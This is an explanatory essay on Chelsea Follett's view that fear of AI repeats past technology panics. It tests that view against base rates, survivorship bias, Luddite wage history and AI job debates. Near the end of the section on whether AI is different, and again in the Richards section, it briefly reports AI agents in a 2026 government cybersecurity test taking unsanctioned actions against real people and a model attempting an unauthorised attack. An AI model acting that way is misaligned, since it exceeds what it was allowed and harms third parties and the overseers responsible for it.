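# Chelsea Follett on Historical Technology Panics and Optimism about AI

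## Who Chelsea Follett is and what she has said about AI

Chelsea Follett is a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, and the managing editor of HumanProgress.org, a Cato project that publishes data and essays on long-term improvements in human life. She writes mostly about how people lived before industry and why some cities became inventive. She has written little about artificial intelligence, but in the public debate over it she holds that people should welcome new machines and not ban them, because fears of earlier machines mostly proved mistaken.

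That position draws on two ideas. A technology panic (some writers say "technopanic" or "tech panic") is widespread alarm about a new technology that later looks exaggerated. Nobody can be certain in the middle of an alarm that it is a panic, so a writer who calls present worry about AI a panic is assuming that the worry is exaggerated, which is the question in dispute. Techno-optimism is the view that technology does, or can be made to do, far more good than harm. Optimists who think technology does good more or less by itself will see little need for regulation, but others think people have to make it do good and may want years of safety research first.

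Chelsea Follett's Cato Institute staff biography lists a BA in government and English from the College of William & Mary and an MA in foreign affairs from the University of Virginia, where she concentrated on international relations and political theory. Forbes included her in the law and policy category of its 30 Under 30 list for 2018. She has written for the *Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today*, *Newsweek*, *The Hill* and *National Review*. Her Simon & Schuster author page adds the libertarian magazine *Reason* and two Virginia newspapers, and lists her as part of Cato's Center for Global Liberty and Prosperity.

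She has published two books. *Centers of Progress: 40 Cities That Changed the World* came out in 2023, according to Big Think. *The Grim Old Days: An Introduction to the Preindustrial Past* followed in autumn 2026. Books-A-Million listed its release date as 20 October, and Cato scheduled a public forum on the book for 5 November.

### HumanProgress.org and its method

Marian Tupy edits HumanProgress.org and hosts the Human Progress podcast with Follett. The site's stated purpose is to teach the public about global improvements in well-being by providing free data on long-term developments. Its Substack newsletter is called *Doomslayer*, and its emails carry the motto "a newsletter that cuts through the gloom".

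The method is to take an alarming claim about the world, find a measure of its subject (child labour, road deaths, incomes), and follow that measure over decades or, where the figures allow, centuries. The long series often shows improvement where the headlines suggest decline. Human Progress' *Employment*, a topic page that mixes the site's own posts with news from elsewhere, has an item on a fall of a third in the number of child labourers since 2000 and another about a robot builder for construction sites. A later Human Progress feed includes a *Wall Street Journal* story about companies whose robots have created a need for human "robot wranglers". Selecting items is also part of the method, and the editors mostly choose encouraging ones.

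Follett judges warnings about a new technology roughly by how similar warnings turned out in the past. When somebody warns that robots will put people out of work, she looks at what happened to work and living standards after earlier warnings, finds that both improved, and gives the new warning less weight. This corrects a real bias, since the press reports factory closures but not a century of rising wages. *The Grim Old Days* fits the same pattern because it describes the low starting point of these long-run improvements.

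The approach has limits that matter for AI. It works best on things that happen often enough to produce data, and century-long averages don't show the people who lost their livelihoods. It is least useful for unprecedented events, such as humans losing control of a machine more capable than its makers, because there is no past data on them.

### Her statements in order of date

Follett's first known contribution is a reply of about 300 words to a *Guardian* opinion piece headed "Are Robots Going To Steal Your Job? Probably." One version on Human Progress has no byline, but the site's employment page lists the reply under her name as "Could a Robot Actually Steal Your Job?", dated 8 April 2016. She cited the Luddites and the livery stables, and wrote that technological progress tends to create more jobs than it destroys. The post is about robots and does not use the words "artificial intelligence".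 She wrote it more than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it seems to be the only piece she has signed that directly addresses whether machines will take people's jobs.

The rest of her record consists of podcast interviews, where the guest does most of the talking and the guest's opinions are easily mistaken for hers. The earliest relevant interview is Human Progress' *Build for the Future* (episode 31, 26 August 2022). Her guest was Jason Feifer, editor in chief of *Entrepreneur* magazine and former host of *Pessimists Archive*, a podcast that grew out of a collection of old press clippings about fears of new technologies. They discussed why people panic at change. In the Human Progress transcript, Follett asks how to "combat the instinctive reaction to panic", so she assumed the reaction is a mistake.

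Follett discussed AI itself at greatest length in Human Progress' *How AI Could Shape the Future*, an interview with Will Duffield, a Cato colleague who studies speech and internet governance. It came out in January 2023, but they probably recorded it in December 2022, because Duffield describes the attention to ChatGPT as only a couple of weeks old. Follett said her team already used DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for many of the illustrations on the site. She also said that AI "can, of course, create jobs as well", and closed by calling this "an exciting time to be alive".

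Just before that closing remark, she told Duffield that, as an experiment, she had asked ChatGPT what to ask him. Only a few of her questions were her own ideas. The rest came from the chatbot, though she varied the wording. Her choice of topics in this interview is therefore poor evidence of what she thinks is important about AI, and her asides are probably better evidence.

James Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer at the American Enterprise Institute, was Follett's guest in episode 44, which Human Progress dates to 6 October 2023. In the transcript, Human Progress' *Reclaiming Our Sci-Fi Future*, she calls his book *The Conservative Futurist* "very refreshing" and says she subscribes to his newsletter. The email announcing the episode, Human Progress' *Creating the sci-fi world we were promised* (2023), says that the United States has a culture problem and that "new technology is feared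 more than it is admired". This comes close to stating the site's own view of technology panics, but the email's introduction has no named author, so the line can be attributed to the site but not to Follett.

The same caution applies to episode 49, which Human Progress published on 3 May 2024 with Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as the guest. In Human Progress' *Human Work in the Age of Smart Machines*, Follett introduces him as there to discuss why "he thinks" robots and AI will not bring widespread technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness caused by machines doing work that people did. The unsigned introduction to the accompanying email, Human Progress' *Human Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), goes further and states in the site's own voice that technology has "so far" created more jobs than it has destroyed. Follett wrote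 nearly the same sentence in 2016, but she stated it as a general rule, that progress "tends to" create more jobs. The email's claim covers only the past, and its next line is the question "Is this time different?"

Two other interviews are related to the subject but are not mainly about AI. In Human Progress' *Digital Technology and the Regulatory State*, Follett talked with Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy researcher at Cato, about policy and what she called "the perceived dangers around new technology". In Human Progress' *Why Building Is Our Safest Way Forward*, she interviewed the psychologist Gena Gorlin about an essay titled "Death Is the Default", which Follett called "really fascinating".

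Follett appears to have published no signed essay about AI from 2023 to 2026, while AI became a central subject of public debate. Human Progress lists a signed essay on innovation, "Cardwell's Cage and How to Break Free", from 17 June 2025. That year she also wrote the essays that preceded her second book. According to the Human Progress list, most of them draw on the work of a particular historian: Peter Laslett on the world before industry, A. Roger Ekirch on the night, Robert Muchembled on smells. "The Grim Truth About the 'Good Old Days'" followed in March 2026. The announced topics for her 21 May appearance on the podcast Infinite Loops (2026) included nostalgia and "why doomsday predictions keep failing", which could apply to AI, but the episode notes do not mention AI.

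### Her place among the optimists

Follett's views are closest to those of her colleagues at Cato. Like Duffield, she distrusts early regulation. She asked him whether there had been any "premature attempts to legislate" on AI, "or is that fortunately not yet?" ChatGPT may have suggested the topic, but "fortunately" sounds like Follett, and it agrees with what she wrote in 2016, when she counted a ban on looms or cars as a loss to everybody. Duffield and Huddleston work on particular rules and statutes, while Follett contributes history to the libertarian case. She does not seem to have taken a position on any specific AI measure, such as a licensing scheme or a rule on liability for damage by AI systems.

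She also has ties to progress studies, a movement of writers and researchers who study what causes material and scientific progress and how to get more of it. *Centers of Progress* covers similar questions about cities. Gorlin's essay first appeared on Progress Forum, an online forum for the movement. Human Progress has published work by Jason Crawford, a leading writer in the field, including "What Is Progress? (Or, Progress Towards What?)" in April 2024. It has also published Louis Anslow, who started Pessimists Archive, on Isaac Asimov and the troubles at OpenAI. Publishing a writer's work is weak evidence of agreeing with all of it, and Follett does not appear to have said where she stands on Crawford's ideas about AI. HumanProgress.org also spends most of its effort persuading people that progress has happened, while progress studies looks for ways to speed it up.

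Follett's views are further from those of accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible and many of whom regard any slowdown as a harm in itself. She shares their dislike of bans and sometimes their enthusiasm, as when she introduced Pethokoukis as a guide to "the epic Sci-Fi future of our dreams". But she does not seem to have called for AI to go faster, and the benefits she names are ordinary ones. She says that looms made clothing cheaper, and she told Duffield that AI has the potential "to make our lives easier".

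Optimists about AI differ most sharply over alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Follett seems to have made no substantive statement on either. The closest is an exchange in the Duffield interview. When she asked about the challenges that AI poses, Duffield brought up alignment, describing a powerful machine that is ordered to make paperclips and strips the whole earth for material. He then discussed propaganda and terrorists with a capable AI assistant, and ended by warning against keeping AI in the hands of a few. Follett replied, "That makes sense," without specifying which part of his answer she meant, and asked how policymakers could regulate without stifling innovation.

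On 2 June 2026 her publication, *Doomslayer*, ran an essay by Saul Zimet on AI and extinction. In *The AI Debate*, Zimet (2026) replies first to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superhuman AI will not care about people unless its makers build the caring in, that nobody knows how to do this, and that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would therefore kill everyone. Zimet compares this outlook to the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft, in which science uncovers things better left alone. The comparison doesn't address their argument, though it may capture a mood.

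Zimet's more serious reply starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and if people keep drawing, they may eventually pull one out. Zimet responds with the physicist David Deutsch's remark that every white ball drawn "reduces the number of black balls in the jar". Knowledge protects people as well as endangering them. An Oxfordshire winter would kill a person without clothes or shelter, and the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago wiped out about three quarters of all species, none of which could deflect it. Zimet adds that an AI strong enough to destroy humanity could probably also find and prevent countless other disasters.

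Deutsch is right that Bostrom's urn leaves out the dangers people face anyway. But a protective invention helps only if it comes out of the urn before the black ball does, and Deutsch's remark doesn't settle which comes first. Asteroids also give little reason to hurry, because impacts on that scale are many millions of years apart. That is a reason to keep learning, but hardly a reason to build a particular machine this decade. A reader could accept everything Deutsch believes about knowledge in general and still suspect that superintelligence, built as companies now build AI, is the black ball. Zimet also suggests that a general intelligence should be able to discover moral truths whether it runs on brain cells or silicon. That may be so, but Yudkowsky worries that it would not care about them.

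Zimet is more guarded about the history of technology panics than Follett was in 2016. He lists earlier fears, including that a nuclear chain reaction would destroy the Earth and that the world's resources would run out before 2000, and says that most proved unfounded. But he grants that "it was never impossible that they might come true" and that the disasters AI's critics predict are also real possibilities.

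## The argument from past technology panics

Follett's historical case against fearing AI comes down to four steps:

1. New technologies have regularly met with alarm.
2. Most of the alarm proved mistaken.
3. Today's fear of AI resembles it.
4. So today's fear of AI is probably mistaken too.

Follett has stated parts of this argument at different times over ten years. She has not written it out in this form, and she has only come close to stating its conclusion.

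"Pessimism about new technologies is not new," Follett wrote on Human Progress in her 2016 reply to the *Guardian*. She quoted the *Guardian* writer making much the same point by tracing the fear of robots back to the Luddites. The Luddites and the livery stable owners, she wrote, were right that machines would transform their industries, but they failed to see the overall effect on human well-being. A stable owner's fear could therefore count as a mistaken technology panic even if he correctly predicted that he would lose his business, because "mistaken" refers to the overall effect on everyone.

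Neither Follett nor Jason Feifer mentions AI in the Human Progress transcript of their 2022 interview, but she asks him about nostalgia and loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. She also points out that "there is such a thing as negative change" and asks how to tell when a change is worthwhile. Anyone who wants to learn from past panics needs an answer, but Feifer doesn't offer a test. Instead, he describes being asked by Warren Hatch, who runs a forecasting company called Good Judgment, for the earliest and latest years in which Gandhi could have been born. Feifer had no idea and said 1940 to 1955, but Gandhi was born in 1869. Hatch's lesson was that people who know little should give wide ranges, which is a reason to doubt very confident predictions about AI, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

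Follett finally applied the history to AI in May 2026, in *Progress is the Exception, Not the Rule*, an episode of the podcast Infinite Loops. The host, Jim O'Shaughnessy, asked her what stood most in the way of people who argue for progress. She answered that "the big battle is probably fear of AI", and called the pushback "just another manifestation of this same thing" that people have seen throughout history. This seems to be her clearest statement on the subject. She attributed the pushback to psychological biases against change and to incumbents who fight whatever threatens them. Her example of an incumbent was Uber and Lyft, which once had to fight the taxi companies and now try to block self-driving cars. She granted that an innovation usually hurts somebody even when it benefits people overall.

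Both causes are probably real, but a motive for a fear doesn't make the fear false. A ride-hailing company may lobby against self-driving cars purely from self-interest, and people would still need to check the accident figures to learn whether the cars are safe. In that answer, Follett also explained only resistance to disruption, which is just part of what frightens people about AI. She did not mention extinction or loss of control.

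### Pessimists Archive

Much of the evidence for the first two steps comes from Pessimists Archive. Louis Anslow started it as a Twitter feed of old newspaper clippings. Feifer, then an editor at the business magazine *Fast Company*, got in touch, and they ran it together for several years, while Feifer made the podcast. They parted in late 2020. Anslow kept the name, and Feifer renamed his show *Build for Tomorrow*.

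These are typical of the alarms that the two men collected:

- In 1878 the *New York Times* warned that nobody would dare speak freely at home once Edison's phonograph could record them, and suggested dealing with Edison by means of "a hemp rope".
- In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa predicted in *Appleton's Magazine* that mothers would stop singing to their children once a machine could do it. As Feifer retells it, the children would then grow up imitating the machines.
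- A 1926 headline read "Jazz Blamed For Murder".
- In 1941 a doctor named Mary Preston described children in the *Journal of Pediatrics* as radio addicts, who took in crime stories from four in the afternoon until bedtime.

The phonograph and jazz examples appear in Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Grady and Castro also point out that Sousa legitimately complained that the machines reproduced composers' work without permission. Congress gave composers a royalty on such copies in 1909. Dismissing Sousa's whole article as panic because it contained a silly prediction would therefore mean overlooking a sound objection.

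Preston's article features in "What Will We Fear Next?", a 2020 episode of Pessimists Archive that HumanProgress.org hosts. Amy Orben, a psychologist, found the article while looking for a historical anecdote to open her doctoral thesis on social media and teenagers. It resembled the conversation she had been having for three years. She later worked out why such fears repeat and called her explanation the Sisyphean cycle of technology panic, after the man in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill forever.

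The cycle begins when a new technology changes how a vulnerable group, usually children, behaves. People then connect the change with a worry they already have, as Americans in the 1950s connected pinball and comic books with juvenile delinquency. Politicians gladly take up the worry, because they can blame a manufacturer without blaming voters or their own policies. They ask scientists for answers, and funding follows. But scientists learn to treat each phenomenon as new, so they don't build on what their predecessors found out about radio. By Orben's estimate, their research lags the technology by five to seven years. Journalists report early findings before other researchers can check them. Then funding and interest shift to a newer technology, and the next group of scientists starts over.

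Orben noticed the likeness to 1941, and she and a co-author also reanalysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents, after counting some 600 million possible ways to analyse it. They found that technology use accounted for less than half a per cent of the differences in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did. The 1941 article gave her a reason to doubt the fear of social media, but she needed data on social media to test that fear. To break the cycle, she proposes more research, begun five or ten years before the public becomes alarmed.

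Feifer then asked two guests what people would fear in five to ten years. Peter Diamandis, an optimist who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, both named artificial intelligence first. Roose had been trying out GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, and worried about its use in elections. He also defended people who raise such worries, saying that years of complaints about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube would make the builders of the next social networks think about hate speech much earlier. He called the argument over facial recognition "a healthy airing out of potential problems".

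If Roose is right, some fears look exaggerated afterwards because people acted on them. O'Shaughnessy, who is as optimistic as Follett, made a related point to her, that people responded to the danger of fire with alarms, escapes and fire departments. A historian who sees only how few buildings burn down now might conclude that people had worried too much.

### How others use the comparison

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives the bluntest version of the argument. It calls the alarm over AI one more panic in a long line and says every earlier one was mistaken. But its examples include a 1964 announcement of an age of famine and warnings from the early 1970s that the planet could not sustain four billion people, neither of which was a fear of a new technology. Follett also mixes the two kinds of fear.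 On Infinite Loops, she discussed Malthus and predictions of climate doom before she got to AI.

The argument depends on its reference class, the past cases used to predict how a new one will turn out. Follett told O'Shaughnessy that the predicted famines didn't come because parents had fewer children once most children survived, and because the Green Revolution raised harvests enormously. That is a good reason to trust inventors to deal with scarcity, but it is weak evidence about whether an invention is itself dangerous. She has not given a comparable explanation of what would keep AI safe.

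The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cites Pessimists Archive in an essay that his firm, a16z, published in 2023. He writes that every technology that matters, "from electric lighting to automobiles to radio to the Internet", has set off a moral panic. But Feifer told Follett that electricity was about the least controversial innovation he had come across, because people first encountered it as a safer replacement for gas lamps. Electricity can also kill, so his example suggests that alarm depends more on how strange a technology seems than on how dangerous it is.

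Andreessen concedes that a panic can have a real basis. He rejects the fear of extinction on separate grounds, claiming that AI has no goals of its own and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also admits that some of the most alarmed people helped invent the technology. Follett's explanation based on incumbents fits these people badly, since they stand to gain from AI. Andreessen suggests other motives, such as wanting to seem important or wanting rules that keep competitors out.

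Grady and Castro describe the history as a "tech panic cycle" with four stages: trusting beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. In 2023 they placed generative AI in the rising panic stage and, for that reason, asked lawmakers to wait. The cycle doesn't allow for a warning that comes true. Its last stage begins, "The tech apocalypse never arrives," so a reader who agrees that AI is somewhere in the cycle has already agreed that the feared disaster won't happen. One of their examples of a fear that faded is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a *Wired* essay from 2000 that had a milder sequel eight years later. Because the essay was about what robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might do in the twenty-first century, eight years without a disaster can't refute it.

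Anslow himself seems a little more open to concern about AI. Rational Optimist Society's *New Podcast* announces an interview in which he compares alarm over AI with earlier alarm over the Walkman, coffee and chess, but also discusses "the only AI fear worth serious consideration".

Saul Zimet's comparison with Lovecraft starts from a cartoon that began circulating in December 2022. It shows a Shoggoth, a monster from Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, holding up a smiley-face mask. The monster stands for a language model, and the mask stands for the training on human ratings that makes its answers polite. Zimet thinks the cartoon caught on because AI's critics share Lovecraft's dread of knowledge. The person who first posted it, under the name TetraspaceWest, gave the narrower reason, quoted by Zimet, that Lovecraft's most powerful creatures are dangerous because they are indifferent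 to people. Someone could believe a future AI would be dangerous for that reason and still welcome nearly all other scientific work.

Zimet argues that the danger comes from intelligence in general, so anyone optimistic about human intelligence should also be optimistic about artificial intelligence. His argument does not really depend on the record of panics, but it works only if the two kinds of intelligence have enough in common. People trust one another's intelligence partly because they share needs, such as food and a habitable planet, and the critics doubt that an AI would share those needs.

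### What past mistakes can show

No critic seems to have answered Follett by name. The objections below are to the argument, which many people make.

A long record of false alarms doesn't show that feared technologies are safer than others. Suppose that inventors produce 1,000 technologies, 50 of them dangerous, and that people fear all 50 as well as 90 per cent of the harmless ones. They then fear 905 technologies and are wrong about 855 of them, or 94 per cent. Yet 50 of the 905 feared technologies are dangerous, which is 5.5 per cent, slightly more than the 5 per cent of all technologies that are dangerous.

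The general rule is:

odds of danger, given fear = odds of danger before × (chance of fear if dangerous ÷ chance of fear if harmless)

In the illustration the fraction is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. Fear would be a sign of safety only if the fraction were below 1, meaning that people feared harmless technologies more readily than dangerous ones. Nobody in this debate has shown that they do. So Follett's history is a good reply to somebody who thinks AI must be dangerous because so many people are afraid of it, but it does very little to answer somebody who has a specific reason for worry. On the same assumptions, a person who put the danger at 30 per cent on other grounds would move to 32 per cent after hearing about the public's fear.

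An optimist can fairly object that the 5 per cent is invented, and that the record also shows how rarely a new technology ends in catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from such a record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Suppose, again as an illustration, that a historian counts 40 panics and no catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe in the next case is then 1 in 42, or 2.4 per cent.

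This figure is not an estimate of the risk from AI. The rule treats all the cases as alike and assumes that, before any evidence, every rate of catastrophe is equally likely. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, lowers the figure to 1 in 82, and applying the original rule to 400 panics would give 1 in 402. But people wouldn't fly with an airline that lost one flight in 402, and this catastrophe would kill everyone. A record of this length, even with no catastrophes, can't show that the risk is low enough for people to accept by their usual standards.

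Jazz and comic books could never have killed off humanity, so an optimist might exclude them from the count, but that would weaken the optimist's argument. If only four of the feared technologies could have killed most people, four cases without a catastrophe give an estimated risk of 1 in 6. The reference class is large only because it includes cases that have little to do with extinction, and removing them leaves almost no data.

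The argument also has a survivorship problem. Historians will always find zero extinctions of their own species, whether the risk was tiny or large, because an extinction would leave nobody to record it. If each of 40 technologies had carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, a civilisation would still have survived all of them about 45 per cent of the time. Smaller disasters are more informative because people survive to record them, and technologies have caused some of those.

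Leaded petrol is an example. In the 1920s, after workers who made the lead additive had died of poisoning, Yandell Henderson of Yale and other health researchers warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The manufacturers won the argument, and drivers spread lead through the world's cities for decades. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. A newspaper reader in 1925 could have seen Henderson's warning and a warning about jazz in the same month, but a collection of mistaken fears would include only the one about jazz, because Henderson was right.

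The word "panic" creates the same selection bias. If a technology panic is alarm that later looks exaggerated, then every past panic was exaggerated by definition, and that record is no evidence that a new alarm is exaggerated too. A fairer test would take all the warnings published in some past year, before anyone knew the outcomes, and count how many came true. Neither Follett nor the other writers who use the comparison offer such a count.

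### Whether AI is a different kind of case

Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered the argument before a Canadian parliamentary committee. In his testimony, on openparliament.ca, he agreed that many of the people who warned about earlier technologies were wrong, but said that some were right, citing nuclear weapons. He argued that general AI differs from earlier machines, which each took over a particular physical or mental task. A general AI might do the thinking that people do when they invent machines. It could "automate the process of automation", which he called "different in kind".

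The difference matters because people had time to recover from earlier shocks. After the car arrived, human engineers still designed the next car, and officials had decades to notice the deaths and write traffic laws. If AI systems design their own successors, the technology might change faster than people can correct their mistakes. Bourgon did not claim to know when this would happen, and agreed that such forecasts are notoriously hard.

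Andreessen complains that each wave of fear about jobs comes with the claim that "this time is different", and the complaint applies to other fears too. Sousa could have made that claim about the phonograph with good reason. Before it, as Feifer told Follett, people could hear music only if somebody was there playing it, yet mothers went on singing after it arrived. So Bourgon has to show that AI would take away whatever allowed people to adjust in the past, not just that it is new. Automated research is at least a plausible way that could happen. The optimists' reply relies on a record of false alarms, but some alarms were justified, including the claim that nuclear weapons were different. The record is a good reason to ask for specifics, but it can't show that the specifics are wrong.

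Researchers can now study some of the specifics directly. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though AISI had switched off some safety filters and knows of no real harm. In October AISI published an inquiry into why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted an unauthorised attack. The incident is evidence about how these systems behave, which a history of how people received the phonograph can't provide, but one incident under permissive conditions doesn't prove that people will lose control of AI.

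## Machines and the end of work

Follett's historical argument is stronger about jobs than about extinction, because people have adopted labour-saving machines for more than two centuries and have left records of what happened to the workers. She makes her own case about jobs in her 2016 post. Her later interview with Jay Richards covers far more, but the answers are his.

### Her reply to Moshe Vardi

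Follett was answering *Are robots going to steal your job?* (2016), in which the computer scientist Moshe Vardi compared automation to heating water. Someone watching the water warm may conclude that heat will only ever make it hotter, but eventually it boils. Similarly, he wrote, people might mistake "the trend of technology both destroying and creating jobs for a law". He noted that American manufacturing output was at a record, but the sector employed fewer people than in the late 1940s. He also cited an Oxford finding that in 2010 only 0.5 per cent of the US labour force worked in industries that had not existed in 2000.

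Follett replied with the examples of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and livery stables, which hired out horses and were losing business to cars by 1918. She said that technology tends to create more jobs than it destroys, and wrote in the Human Progress post that the new jobs tend to be better and the lost ones tend to be "difficult and dangerous".

She gave no figures for either claim and didn't address the boiling water. Vardi already accepted that machines had created jobs in the past, but he was asking why they would continue to do so. Follett did leave some room for doubt by writing that the debate over robots and employment "rages on" and advertising a Cato forum called "Will a Robot Take Your Job?"

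Her editor, Marian Tupy, chaired a forum of that name, and he conceded more in his account of it than she did in her post. In *Will a Robot Take Your Job?*, Tupy (2017) wrote that earlier revolutions reduced the need for human hands, but robots threaten to reduce the need for brains as well, and AI might one day make "even the highest of skills obsolete". He still thought it more likely that people would adapt, perhaps by fusing with the machines.

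### The interview with Jay Richards

Human Progress published the Richards interview in May 2024, but Richards says "here we are in 2022" and Follett mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. They probably recorded it in December 2022, so Richards was judging ChatGPT in its first weeks.

In the Human Progress transcript, Follett puts the worries to him fairly. She asks whether this time is different "because now machines are getting smarter", how a universal basic income relates to fears of mass unemployment, and whether writers should worry as machines get better at writing. She neither challenges nor endorses his answers.

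Richards starts with the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose everyone has a job, and a machine then makes a third of the work unnecessary.
2. If the amount of work were fixed, a third of the workers would have nothing to do.
3. But the machine makes some goods cheaper, so buyers have money left over.
4. They spend it on other things, and businesses hire people to provide them.

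As evidence, he says that about 90 per cent of Americans lived and worked on farms or in connection with them around the founding, about half did in 1900, and under 2 per cent do now. If the amount of work were fixed, nearly everyone would be unemployed. His figures for the early dates are a little high. Tupy gives 40 per cent of the labour force for 1900 and 1.5 per cent for 2017, and most economic historians' estimates for 1800 are closer to 75 or 80 per cent than to 90. The argument still holds with the lower figures, because an economy that moved even 40 per cent of its workers off the land without lasting mass unemployment can't have had a fixed amount of work.

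But the farm figures don't show whether people or machines will do the new work. Former farmhands found jobs in factories and offices because no machine could do those jobs more cheaply. Someone can agree that the amount of work is unlimited and still expect machines to do most of it.

Richards replies that machines and people are not alike enough for one to replace the other. He calls AI "almost all marketing hype", a set of statistical algorithms that do nothing beyond what their designers intended, and says that however good a tractor gets, it won't turn into an ox. But tractors replaced oxen without turning into them. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can do a job needs to know how well it does the work and at what cost, not whether it has a mind.

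There is still hype about AI, as Richards said, and companies may well exaggerate what they can automate. But the hype is now a poor reason to think, as he did, that replacement won't happen. By late 2026 AI agents write and test software with little supervision, and AI models have proved theorems that mathematicians had not. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, agents also acted against real people and organisations, which their designers did not intend.

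Richards did better with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Richards says 1995), yet nobody has built a robot housekeeper like Rosey in *The Jetsons*. Picking up a glass takes a great deal of computation that a three-year-old does without thinking. Richards concluded that some coders were more likely to lose work than people with good social skills, at a time when many people still recommended coding as the safe career. The paradox is little comfort to desk workers, however, because it is about which work machines take over first and gives little indication of where they will stop.

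Richards also mentions a 1960s letter in which a group of scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson that a "cybernetic revolution" would take all the jobs and the government would have to support people. He seems to mean the "Triple Revolution" memorandum of 1964, whose signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling as well as economists, writers and activists. They were wrong about the years that followed, since US unemployment fell below 4 per cent later in the decade. Richards calls today's case for a basic income "exactly the same argument". The remedy may be the same, but the machines of 1964 could not hold a conversation or write a program, so the signatories' mistake isn't strong evidence about machines that can.

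He also objects to a basic income because it pays people not to work and so discourages them from finding something new to do. This worry is reasonable if new jobs are available, but much weaker if they aren't.

The interview is most useful on the speed of disruption. Follett reminds Richards that he has called this the real challenge, and Richards agrees that a whole industry employing hundreds of thousands of people could suddenly disappear. His example of rapid change is recorded music, which went through five or six formats in his lifetime, while the move off the farms took generations. There may be more jobs in two years, he says, but for a man who can't pay his mortgage, "It still doesn't solve your problem." He advises individuals to get a liberal arts education with some technical skills on the side, but offers little to help the man with the mortgage.

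### What happened to the Luddites

British workers in the early nineteenth century waited much longer than two years. When spinning machines took work from people who spun yarn at home, many turned to weaving, which was booming because yarn had become cheap. Power looms followed about a generation later. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* draws on a 2024 article by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to describe the result. One power loom could produce more cotton cloth than 10 to 20 weavers working at home, and the factories needed relatively few people to tend the looms. Cotton handloom weavers' average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while factory workers earned about 120 pence throughout.

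These wages are not adjusted for prices. The power loom can't explain the whole fall, because by the usual estimates Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, against some 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was also easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up. Still, the figures fit poorly with Follett's claim that new jobs tend to be better. A weaver who left the loom at home for a factory job in 1820 earned half of what weaving had paid in 1806.

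David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the day, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* in which he conceded that machinery could make workers redundant and leave them worse off.

Wages rose slowly for workers in general, and economic historians call the period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester in the 1840s. Robert Allen, who named it, found from estimates of output and pay that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the century, as the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) also notes.

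The Economist defends the machines on the grounds that wages grew no more slowly during the pause than in the half-century before it, and that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. It argues that pay stagnated because steam power spread slowly, and that any rise in pay was remarkable while the population was growing so fast. Britain's population roughly tripled over that century, so the employment figure shows that the economy found work for the extra people. That is a real achievement, but it hardly shows that machines created more jobs than they destroyed. Even if machines did not cause the pause, workers at the time still had to wait for most of the gains.

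According to an article in the magazine National Review, the Luddites were broadly right about their own prospects and their children's, but "hugely wrong" about their grandchildren's. This fits the evidence better than Follett's view that they were right about their industry and wrong about human well-being, because some of them suffered losses that lasted for the rest of their working lives.

The journalist Brian Merchant, in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), doubts that the Luddites were afraid of technology. In his account, they were skilled workers who knew the machines well and were fighting over who would gain from them. They objected to owners who used machinery to cut pay and to replace trained adults with cheaper, untrained workers, many of them children, and they often spared the machines of owners who dealt fairly. Follett writes that Luddites smashed mechanised looms, and in Lancashire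 they did, but the movement began among Nottinghamshire knitters who broke stocking frames. Those frames had been in use for about two hundred years, which supports Merchant's argument.

If Merchant is right, the Luddites are a poor example of a technology panic. They could have agreed with Follett that everyone would enjoy cheaper clothing and still have asked why they should be the ones harmed. The economist Carl Frey similarly argues in the Oxford Martin School's *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* that the Luddites "were right to fight back" because they were not going to benefit.

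### The condition behind the optimistic case

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. A machine that takes over a task reduces demand for workers. It also lowers costs, which raises demand for whatever people still do, and it may create new tasks. The IMF article calls this last process the reinstatement effect and gives telephone operators and software designers as examples. The effect became stronger in the later nineteenth century and helped raise wages, but only because people had an advantage over machines at the new tasks. Follett's rule that technology creates more jobs than it destroys depends on this condition, which her post doesn't mention.

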